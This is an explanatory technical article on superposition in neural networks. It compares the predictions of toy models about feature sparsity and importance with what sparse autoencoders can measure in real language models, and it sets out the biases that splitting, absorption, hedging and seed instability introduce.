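# Measuring feature sparsity and importance in real language models to test toy models of superposition

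## What do toy models of superposition predict, and from which quantities?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies what those numbers represent. This would be easier if each neuron (a single position in such a list) responded to one recognisable property of the text. Some neurons do, but they seem to be rare in large language models, and many neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. Superposition is one proposed explanation for this mixing.

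The explanation starts from features instead of neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a particular politician, that a network by hypothesis represents as a direction in its activation space. The width of this space, m, is its number of dimensions. If feature i has value xᵢ and direction Wᵢ, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ, where n is the number of features in the data.

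A space of width m has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more than m features only by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap of two features is the inner product of their directions after scaling both to unit length, so it is 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature by projecting the activation onto its direction also picks up a bit of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

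Superposition can cause little interference between features. The number of nearly orthogonal directions in an m-dimensional space grows exponentially with m, and if most features are zero on most inputs, overlapping features are seldom active together. Whether superposition helps a model therefore depends on how often features occur and how much worse the model performs when it loses one. Researchers choose these quantities when they build a toy model, but they have to measure them in a trained language model before they can test any prediction that depends on them.

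### The 2022 model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze a list of features into too few dimensions and then recover it. The input x has n entries, one per feature. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, m smaller than n, compresses it. The same matrix, transposed, expands it again, and the network then adds a bias b and applies a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

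h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts W and b to minimise a weighted squared error,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a multiplier that the experimenter sets by hand.

In the synthetic data, each feature is non-zero with a firing probability p, and when it fires it takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Sparsity is 1 − p. The mean active count, Ē, is the average number of features active per input, which equals the sum of all the firing probabilities. Elhage and colleagues chose this set-up because they believed that most real features are rare, that there are more features than neurons, and that features differ in importance. They mostly gave every feature the same p and made importance decrease geometrically, for instance Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ for 20 features in 5 dimensions.

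The ReLU at the output makes all the difference. For a version without it (and with normally distributed inputs), the loss reduces to roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. In this linear network, the benefit of storing extra features never outweighs the harm from overlap, so the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and discards the rest, much as principal component analysis would.

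With the ReLU the accounting changes. Take an input on which a single feature i is active with value 1. The loss is then

Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative, the ReLU clips the leak to zero, so it adds no error. A negative enough bias bⱼ also removes a small positive leak, but it reduces the output for feature j when that feature is present. The remaining error comes mainly from inputs where two or more overlapping features fire together. For independent features, these inputs become rare much faster than the features themselves, since halving p quarters the probability that a given pair fires together.

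### Dropped, shared or given its own dimension

Elhage and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that has two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When the features are dense, the model represents the two most important ones in a dimension each and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and leaves out only the least important. At 90%, it represents all five as a pentagon.

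A network can drop a feature, store it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own. If the network drops the feature, the feature's direction has a length near zero and the bias fills in its average value. To isolate what determines the outcome, the team trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first and the firing probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. The resulting map has three regions with apparently sharp borders.

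In an algebraic version of the same case, both features fire independently with probability p, the first has importance 1, and the second has importance I ≤ 1. We can then compare two ways of using the single dimension.

In the antipodal solution, W = [1, −1] and the bias is zero. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and returns ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). When only one feature fires, the network reconstructs it exactly. When both fire, the network returns the difference between them for the larger feature and zero for the smaller, so both errors equal the smaller value. The mean square of the smaller of two independent uniform numbers is 1/6, and both features fire with probability p², so the expected loss is p²(1 + I)/6.

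The alternative, W = [1, 0], stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. The best constant guess for the dropped feature is its mean, p/2, and the expected loss is I times the feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4).

Sharing is cheaper when p²(1 + I)/6 < I(p/3 − p²/4), which rearranges to

p < 4I / (2 + 5I)

For two equally important features, the threshold is 4/7, or 0.57. If the second feature is a tenth as important, the threshold is 0.16. When I is above 1, the first feature is the one to drop, and the threshold is 4/(5 + 2I). Far below the threshold, at p = 0.05 and I = 1, dropping a feature produces about nineteen times as much loss as sharing.

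When I = 1, the threshold is at p = 4/7, where both solutions have a loss of about 0.109. The lowest loss rises with p at a rate of 0.38 just below the threshold and 0.05 just above it, and the best weight for the second feature jumps from −1 to 0. Physicists call this kind of switch a first-order phase change, and Elhage and colleagues use the term loosely to mean a discontinuous change.

The threshold also depends on the distribution of a feature's values when it fires. Elhage and colleagues use a uniform distribution and say in a footnote that the choice is arbitrary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through the same example with features that are either on or off. When both features fire, both are read as zero, so each error is as large as it can be. The survey's calculation decodes a dropped feature as 0 and finds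 that sharing gives a lower average error when the firing probability p is below 1/2. As the survey points out, guessing the mean would do better, and with that guess the threshold falls to 1/3. The table below gives the firing probabilities below which sharing has the lower error, with the mean guessed for the dropped feature in both columns.

| Importance of the second feature | Values uniform on [0, 1] | Values 0 or 1 |
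|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0098 |

For unimportant features, changing the distribution moves the border by a factor of two. This error is tolerable if real features fire once in ten thousand tokens, but serious if they are near the border.

The calculation can be extended to features with different firing probabilities. If the first feature fires with probability p₁ and the second with p₂, sharing beats dropping the second when p₁(1 + I)/6 < I(1/3 − p₂/4). The second feature's own rarity almost cancels, because dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, but a rare feature also seldom collides with its partner. The result therefore depends mostly on how often the first feature fires. The average firing probability doesn't capture this, since two data sets with the same average can pair features very differently.

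All of this compares hand-picked solutions. Training could find a better one, and in one corner of the map it does. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solves the expected loss exactly for two features in one dimension, leaving out the bias. Besides the expected solutions, he finds one in which both weights settle near 1/√2, so the network stores a blend of the two features and cannot recover them separately. This solution appears when features are dense and both are important. The missing bias probably explains it. At I = 1 the blend's loss is p/3 − p²/4, exactly the loss from dropping one feature and filling in its mean, which a network without a bias cannot do. McGrath also finds that across some borders the best weights shift gradually from one arrangement to another as sparsity changes, which accounts for a blurry patch where the three regions meet. For three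 features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues again compare selected solutions, and leave out the one in which all three features share the dimensions.

### Fractions of a dimension

Once many features compete for many dimensions, "shared" covers a lot of different arrangements. Elhage and colleagues measure how much room each feature gets with a quantity they call feature dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

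where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to unit length and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator is the strength with which the network stores the feature, and the denominator counts, in effect, how many features lie along its direction. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1. In an antipodal pair each feature scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three directions at 120° in a plane the squared overlaps are 1/4 each, so each feature scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

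Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, and varied the sparsity. As features became rarer, the average number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly, holding at 1 and again, over a wide range of sparsities, at 1/2. The values for individual features clustered at a few fractions, which the team matched to shapes: 3/4 to the tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 to the triangle, 1/2 to the antipodal pair, 2/5 to the pentagon and 3/8 to the square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how charges that repel one another spread out over a sphere. The resemblance arises because, if the stored features all have unit length and equal importance, minimising interference amounts to spreading points over a sphere under a slightly unusual repulsion. The team thought the pattern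 might be "too elegant to be true", and suspected that it was partly a peculiarity of the model.

Differences in how often features fire distort the shapes their directions form. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five features that each fire with probability 0.05, then changed the firing probability of one of them. The other directions move away from that feature as it becomes more frequent and towards it as it becomes rarer. When it is roughly 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapses into two antipodal pairs and the network no longer represents the rare feature. A feature's own rarity matters here, unlike in the two-feature calculation, because adjacent directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap. A frequent neighbour therefore adds error to the rare feature's output on many inputs where the rare feature is absent, while representing the rare feature helps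 on only a few inputs.

The toy model makes a simpler prediction about the total number of features stored. When the number of features n was much larger than the width m, doubling the width doubled the number of features that the networks stored, so the number per dimension depended on sparsity and hardly on n or m separately. Elhage and colleagues adapt a bound of similar form from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. To recover all n features, the width must be at least of order n·p·log(1/p), where p is the probability that a feature is active. When all features are equally frequent, n·p is the mean active count Ē, so the bound becomes Ē·log(1/p). It therefore depends mostly on how many features are active at once. The total number of features matters mainly because, for a given active count, having more features means that each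 must be rarer.

### A second toy model, solved exactly

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies the same question in a different model, a network that must compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ². The network has D squaring neurons, fewer than the number of features, and the coefficient vᵢ represents the importance of feature i. Scherlis and colleagues define a feature's capacity with a formula that Shi and colleagues show is algebraically identical to feature dimensionality. Each feature's capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed D.

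That turns the three fates into a budgeting problem. At the optimum, every feature that shares must yield the same reduction in loss for one more sliver of capacity; if it did not, the network could lower its loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. Call that common rate λ. A feature whose yield is below λ even for its first sliver gets nothing. A feature whose yield still exceeds λ when it already has a full dimension keeps the dimension to itself. In this model the solution is explicit: a feature shares when

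2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ

A feature shares a dimension with others only if its importance falls within a certain band. Below the band it is dropped, and above it the feature gets its own dimension. The kurtosis k of the features is their fourth moment divided by the square of their variance, and it measures how much a distribution consists of rare, large values. If k is 3 (the value for a normal distribution) or less, no features share, and the D most important ones take up all D dimensions.

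Kurtosis plays the role here that sparsity plays in the other model. A feature that is zero except with probability p, when it takes a fixed size with a random sign, has kurtosis 1/p. At p = 0.01, the sharing band, which is the range of importance where features are in superposition, spans a factor of about 50. At p = 1/3 the band closes. Importance ranks the features, and sparsity determines how wide a range of that ranking is in superposition. Applying the result to a real network therefore requires the whole importance curve, because an average importance cannot show how many features fall inside the band.

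The two models agree on the three fates and on the direction in which sparsity and importance affect them, but on little else. In the quadratic model, if one feature is at least (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as each of N − 1 equally important others, it keeps its own dimension at any sparsity. With six features and three neurons, that threshold is 2.5 times. In the ReLU model with 20 features and 5 dimensions, enough sparsity puts even the most important feature into superposition. The quadratic model also arranges its features in one large, loosely structured block, while the ReLU model forms small polytopes. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the ReLU results before they came out, likewise reported that the phase diagram looks quite different with other activation functions. A language model is therefore unlikely to reproduce the number 4/7 or a population of pentagons,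 and the ordering of fates is safer to look for.

### What the predictions take for granted

The basic experiments use independent features, but features in real models are correlated, and correlation changes which features get nearby directions and which get orthogonal ones. The toy features are also never negative, which the model relies on when it clips negative interference to zero, and they usually all have the same probability of being active. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in real networks to be non-uniform, and wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory of that case.

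Toy models also make an assumption about the training objective. The 2022 network is trained to reconstruct every feature in its input, with errors weighted by each feature's known importance. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and its loss contains no term for features. This difference matters because how a network treats a feature can depend on the task and on how the loss penalises large errors, even when the features and their sparsity are known. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which a layer of 50 neurons must apply a ReLU to each of a larger set of sparse features. Under squared error, the 2022 network readily stores features in shared dimensions, but this network handled half of the features and ignored the rest. It spread its errors evenly over the features only when the exponent in the loss was raised to values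 between 2.5 and 8.

The analyses show which arrangement of features has the lowest loss, but gradient descent does not always reach it. In the pentagon experiment, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best one, because training often got stuck in the wrong shape. McGrath's exact solution shows why this might happen. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two minima, and near a phase change the better one can be much harder for gradient descent to reach. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Random initialisation still put several features on the same neuron, and regularisation or noise kept them there. A neuron that responds to several features is therefore weak evidence that sharing neurons gives the lowest loss.

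This limits what the toy models can explain. They show that superposition minimises the loss at certain values of p, I, n and m. That explains superposition in a real network only if the network's own values fall where the analysis applies and training brought it near the optimum. In 2022 the evidence that real networks' values fall there was qualitative. For example, Elhage and colleagues noted that the share of mixed neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 rises with depth, as it should if deeper layers detect rarer things. They also noted that language models know of several of them, and guessed that their names appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. They had little other evidence of how rare features are in a language model.

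The central open questions in "Toy Models of Superposition" are how realistic the toy models are, how anyone could tell, and whether the importance and sparsity curves of a real model can be estimated. The paper calls these curves the most important properties for understanding the problem, if one takes the toy models seriously. It suggests training models of various sizes or with various amounts of regularisation, observing the loss and the sparsity of the neurons, and trying to infer the curves from those. Another open question is whether superposition would fade in a large enough network, stay constant as a share of the stored features, or even increase. The answer depends on the shape of the two curves and on how quickly the importance of the next feature in line falls towards zero.

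## What can be measured in a real model in place of the toy model's features?

Unlike a toy model, a language model does not come with a list of its features, so researchers comparing the two need something countable to use in place of features. They can use vocabulary tokens, concepts named in advance, or the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rebuild a model's activations using a few units from a large dictionary.

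Tokens are the easiest to count. A language model processes text as words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its embedding matrix gives each of them a direction. If each token is treated as a feature, the number of features is the size of the vocabulary, and each feature's firing probability is its token's frequency in the text. But every position holds exactly one token, so the mean number of active features is always 1 and no two features ever fire together. The collisions that limit superposition in the toy models therefore never happen. Tokens also leave out everything the model computes from context, such as whether a passage is about law.

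A researcher can choose concepts in advance, label text for each one, and train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations. The labels give the firing probability and the probe gives a direction. This works well for one concept at a time, but it cannot show how many features there are, because it covers only the concepts someone thought to look for, and people probably think of frequent properties first. Shi and colleagues grade a successful probe as evidence that the activations contain the information, which is weaker than evidence that the network uses it.

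SAE latents don't require a list or labels, so they are the main candidate for estimating the number of features and how often they fire. However, they can fail in more ways than the other stand-ins.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers train an SAE on activations collected from a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the network as

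f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

where a is an activation, f is the list of latent values and â is the reconstruction. The encoder decides which latents fire and how strongly. The decoder adds up one direction per active latent, much as the toy model adds up its feature directions. The function σ sets most latents to zero. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λS

where S penalises latent activity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many versions add a further term that tries to revive latents that have stopped firing.

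The main versions of SAEs differ in how they keep the number of active latents low. The original uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent values. This penalises large values as well as numerous ones, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly features are present. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect activation shrinkage. Instead of using a penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and outputs zero below it. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activation from only the first few hundred latents, which pushes general features to the front of the dictionary.

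The usual measure of success is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. The loss does not compare the latents with the language model's features. Researchers hope that if activations are sparse sums of feature directions, the best sparse reconstruction will use those directions.

### Imposing sparsity in order to measure it

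An SAE can't show that features are sparse, because its designer decides how sparse the latents will be. With the TopK rule, L0 (the average number of latents active on one token) is k, and the average firing frequency is k divided by the number of latents. The main experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a k of 64 and 16,384 latents, so the average latent fires on 0.39% of tokens. This average would be the same on any text and in any model, including one with random weights.

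Training with a sparsity penalty still involves choosing L0, though less visibly, because the penalty coefficient λ determines it. For their L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches a preset target. Chen and colleagues adjust the bias of each latent to control how often it fires. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, this method sorts latents into groups with different target frequencies. A histogram of firing frequencies from such an SAE would partly reflect those targets.

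The choice of L0 does not fully determine some measurements, such as how firing is divided among the latents and how fast the reconstruction gets worse as L0 falls, so these can carry information about the language model. They still depend on L0, however, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that a wrong L0 leads to wrong features.

### Splitting and absorption

Comparing latents with features requires a feature whose occurrences are known. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a word as that feature. They worked mostly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and with the SAEs of *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection that covers every layer of that model. Each prompt lists a few words with their first letters, then a final word whose first letter the model has to give. For each letter,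 they trained a linear probe on the activation at the final word, then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

No SAE matched the probes. At low L0 the letter latents rarely fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones, and at high L0 they missed few right words but often fired on wrong ones. The cleanest letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

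Some of the shortfall comes from splitting, where several latents each cover part of one feature. In an SAE on the first layer, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by checking whether a probe that uses two latents does much better than a probe that uses one. If a feature splits into two latents that never fire together, the feature count rises by one, the two firing probabilities add up to the original one, and the mean active count stays the same. The two latents are also negatively correlated, but this correlation gives no information about how "starts with L" relates to other features.

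Uppercase and lowercase "L" could be treated as two legitimate features rather than one, and Chanin and colleagues agree that either description can be useful. But this ambiguity makes it harder to estimate the number of features. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that latents change with the size of the dictionary and can be merged across dictionaries. If a bigger dictionary keeps producing finer pieces, the number of latents mainly reflects the dictionary size the researcher chose.

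Absorption does more damage because it is harder to notice. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies starting with S. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with four known features in orthogonal directions, one firing on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then let one of the 5% features fire only when the 25% feature did. One latent then fired for the general feature except when the specific one was present, and another fired for the specific feature and pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. When both features are present, this SAE reconstructs the input just as well with one active latent as the correct dictionary does with two. If decoder directions have unit length, the L1 penalty on such an input falls from 2 to 1.41.

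These numbers can be used to calculate what a researcher would measure without knowing the true features. The general feature would seem to fire on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, and the mean active count would be 0.35 instead of 0.40. The two features have a correlation of +0.40, but their latents have a correlation of −0.11 because the latents never fire together. The latents' directions overlap by 0.71, although the features are orthogonal. This overlap would look like heavy superposition, even though the space has 50 dimensions for only four features.

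In Gemma-2-2B, a latent in layer 3 fires on most tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches). It doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction is about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting it hurt the model's answer about the first letter far more than deleting any other latent, but after Chanin and colleagues projected the S direction out of it, deleting it no longer had a significant effect. Anyone who measures importance by deleting latents would therefore attribute part of the importance of "starts with S" to "short".

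Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and suggest that changing an SAE's size or sparsity would not be enough to remove it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption and less splitting with a different architecture, on the first-letter task in the same model. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures absorption more finely. It takes words that the probe classifies correctly and computes how much of the letter's direction comes from other latents when the letter's own latents supply too little. A score like this could be used to correct the firing probability of a labelled feature, but there is nothing to compare with for unlabelled features, which are the reason to use an SAE.

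### What a limited dictionary misses

A dictionary can also have too few latents, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this to be the normal situation in language models. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes the resulting problem, hedging, in which a latent for one feature takes on part of a correlated feature.

The squared error explains why. Suppose a latent fires with value 1 exactly when feature A is present, and feature B has no latent. Both features have size 1 and their directions are orthogonal. The decoder bias can supply the average amount of B on inputs without A. The error is then smallest if the latent's direction includes B with a weight of

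P(B | A) − P(B | not A)

The weight is zero for independent features. If B accompanies 60% of the occurrences of A and 10% of other inputs, the weight is 0.5, and the latent points well away from A. B is then missing from the count of features, and its correlation with A can't be measured because only one latent is left. Deleting that latent also removes some of B, which makes A look more important than it is. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlations in synthetic data, explained variance rose for most architectures while the latents became slightly worse at detecting true features, as one would expect from hedging.

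Dead latents, which never fire on the test data, make the size of the dictionary a poor estimate of the number of features. Leaving them out solves that problem, but the line between dead and rare is arbitrary. During training, Gerasimov and colleagues treat a latent as dead once it has not fired for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, and then train it to reconstruct what the other latents miss. Elhage and colleagues guessed that features such as the names of politicians might occur about once in a million tokens. A latent that correctly tracks a feature that rare has about an 85% chance of not firing in 20 batches (163,840 tokens), if the feature's occurrences are independent. The training method may therefore pull latents away from the features for which the toy models predict the most superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found that many "dead" latents in their low-L0 SAEs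 occasionally fired.

Features that no latent represents end up in the reconstruction error, which Shi and colleagues discuss as "dark matter". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with an L0 of 160 that explained 85% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 80.5% in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B. We can't infer the number of missing features from the unexplained 15 to 20%, because a rare feature adds variance roughly in proportion to its firing probability. A thousand features that each fire once in a million tokens add about as much variance as one feature of the same size that fires once in a thousand. An SAE can therefore leave out most of the features and still reconstruct well. The number of features and the mean active count then come out too low, and the typical firing probability too high. Some of the error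 may also come from features that aren't single directions, such as curved or multidimensional ones.

### Latents that change from run to run

Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed that two SAEs trained on the same activations, with different random starting weights, can learn substantially different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often individual latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small, older language model, with the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a latent whose direction overlapped with it by at least 0.7. By this test, 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs) and 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). More training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%.

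The unstable latents also fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and they more often respond to fragments of words or to punctuation. Pooling the latents of several runs would inflate the number of features, and most of the excess would probably be latents that rarely fire.

Unstable latents matter little to an SAE's reconstruction, which is encouraging for those who want to use SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of either stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, making the unstable sets four times as large because unstable latents fire less often. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the model's prediction loss only modestly. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more harm. Based on average frequencies, the unstable sets accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings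 as the stable sets (4 × 0.18% against 0.44%), so rarity does not explain the difference.

Unstable latents also have some structure. Together they lie in a part of the activation space that has fewer effective dimensions than the part stable latents occupy, and that part is much the same from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lie in one plane. SAEs found the ordinary features in nearly every run, while latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAE finds the plane, but nothing favors one set of directions within it over another. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent, but if it also happens in GPT-2, the firing probabilities and overlaps of the latents involved depend partly on the random starting weights.

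Stability also depends on the type of SAE. An SAE trained with an L1 penalty had more reproducible latents but left a larger residual. At a similar L0, 81% of its latents were stable and only 0.3% were unstable, and its explained variance was 0.83 instead of 0.89.

The table compares each distortion with a dictionary that has exactly one latent per feature.

| Distortion | Number of features | Firing probability | Importance | Correlation |
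|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Too high | Too low for each piece | Divided among the pieces | False negative correlation between pieces |
| Absorption | Little changed | Too low for the general feature | Shifts from general to specific feature | Positive correlation turns negative |
| Hedging | Too low | Missing for the merged feature | Too high for the latent that takes on the other feature | Hidden inside one latent |
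| Dead latents | Too high if counted, too low if they should track rare features | Rare features missing | Rare features missing | Rare features missing |
| Seed instability | Too high if runs are pooled | Uncertain, mostly for rare latents | Uncertain, but small per latent | Arbitrary within a shared subspace |
| Reconstruction error | Too low | Typical value too high | Missing for unrepresented features | Missing for unrepresented features |

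The errors have opposite signs, so they could partly cancel. But this isn't reliable, because how much they cancel depends on the dictionary size, L0 and how many features form hierarchies.

### Comparison with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests of SAE quality can detect an SAE that has learned hardly anything about the features. They compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained under one of three restrictions: the decoder directions were frozen at random values, the encoder was frozen at random values, or each decoder direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and guessing would give 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing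 latents alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Verbal descriptions of latents predicted their firing almost as well in SAEs whose decoders stayed near their random initialization (0.88) as in fully trained SAEs (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE has found a meaningful decomposition.

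Their summary, that the random baselines match trained SAEs, is a little too strong, because it relies on the best of the three baselines for each test and no single baseline is close on all of them. Across the models and layers they tested, with three runs each, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The baseline that does best is also less random than it sounds. A direction that overlaps its starting point by 0.8 can still overlap any direction at right angles to that starting point by 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically overlap by about 0.02, so training can turn such a latent a long way towards a real feature.

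Even so, a latent that is easy to describe and useful for a probe need not correspond to a feature, and its firing frequency need not match a feature's frequency. If a trained SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies as an SAE with a frozen encoder, we would learn about the dictionary and the sparsity rule, but little about the language model.

Stability across runs is a better filter. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although verbal descriptions of the latents could still score well. Restricting a measurement to stable latents would therefore remove much of what an SAE finds in a model that has learned nothing, but not the biases that all runs share. Absorption lowers the training loss whenever one feature implies another, so SAEs with different starting weights should tend to learn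 the same faulty latents, which would pass as stable.

### Calibration on synthetic data

Testing an SAE on data with known features would show directly how wrong it is. The synthetic model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The features' firing probabilities follow a power law from 0.4 down to 0.0005. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a more specific feature can fire only when its parent does, and further correlations connect features across the whole set. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect is also true in language models.

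No SAE detected the features well. The best, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Features not being directions can't explain the gap, because this data was constructed so that they are.

Neither Chanin and Garriga-Alonso nor Korznikov and colleagues compare estimated with true firing probabilities, which is the calibration that matters most for testing toy models. Precision and recall imply it, however. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Both count the same correct firings, so

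estimated p / true p = recall / precision

With an F1 of 0.88, the estimated firing probability could be correct (if precision and recall are equal), 18% too low (precision 0.98, recall 0.80) or 22% too high (precision 0.80, recall 0.98). In both the synthetic data and Gemma-2-2B, raising L0 raises recall and lowers precision, so features look rarer than they are when L0 is low and more common when it is high. A firing probability estimated from a matched latent might therefore be off by tens of percent, which is tolerable when real features may differ in frequency by factors of thousands. The probes had an average recall of 0.968 and an average precision of 0.980, which suggests an error of only about 1%.

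The larger error comes from features that have no matching latent. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and firing probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

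The most frequent 8% of features in this data account for about 55% of all firings, which helps explain why reconstruction is so much better than recovery. The median feature fires on 0.045% of inputs. If an SAE recovers exactly the most frequent 8%, the median recovered feature fires on about 4.2% of inputs, nearly 100 times the true median. With the 43% of features that TopK recovers, the median firing rate is still about 17 times too high. The average firing rate over all latents would be correct in both cases, but only because the experimenters supplied the correct L0 and dictionary size.

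This test may be harder for SAEs than a real model, because random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, five times as much as in Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. They also ran their SAEs on the synthetic model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where TopK again came closest to the true directions and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best among the architectures they tried, which did not include plain TopK. The two teams score recovery differently, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a ranking that depends this much on the set-up is a weak basis for choosing an SAE architecture.

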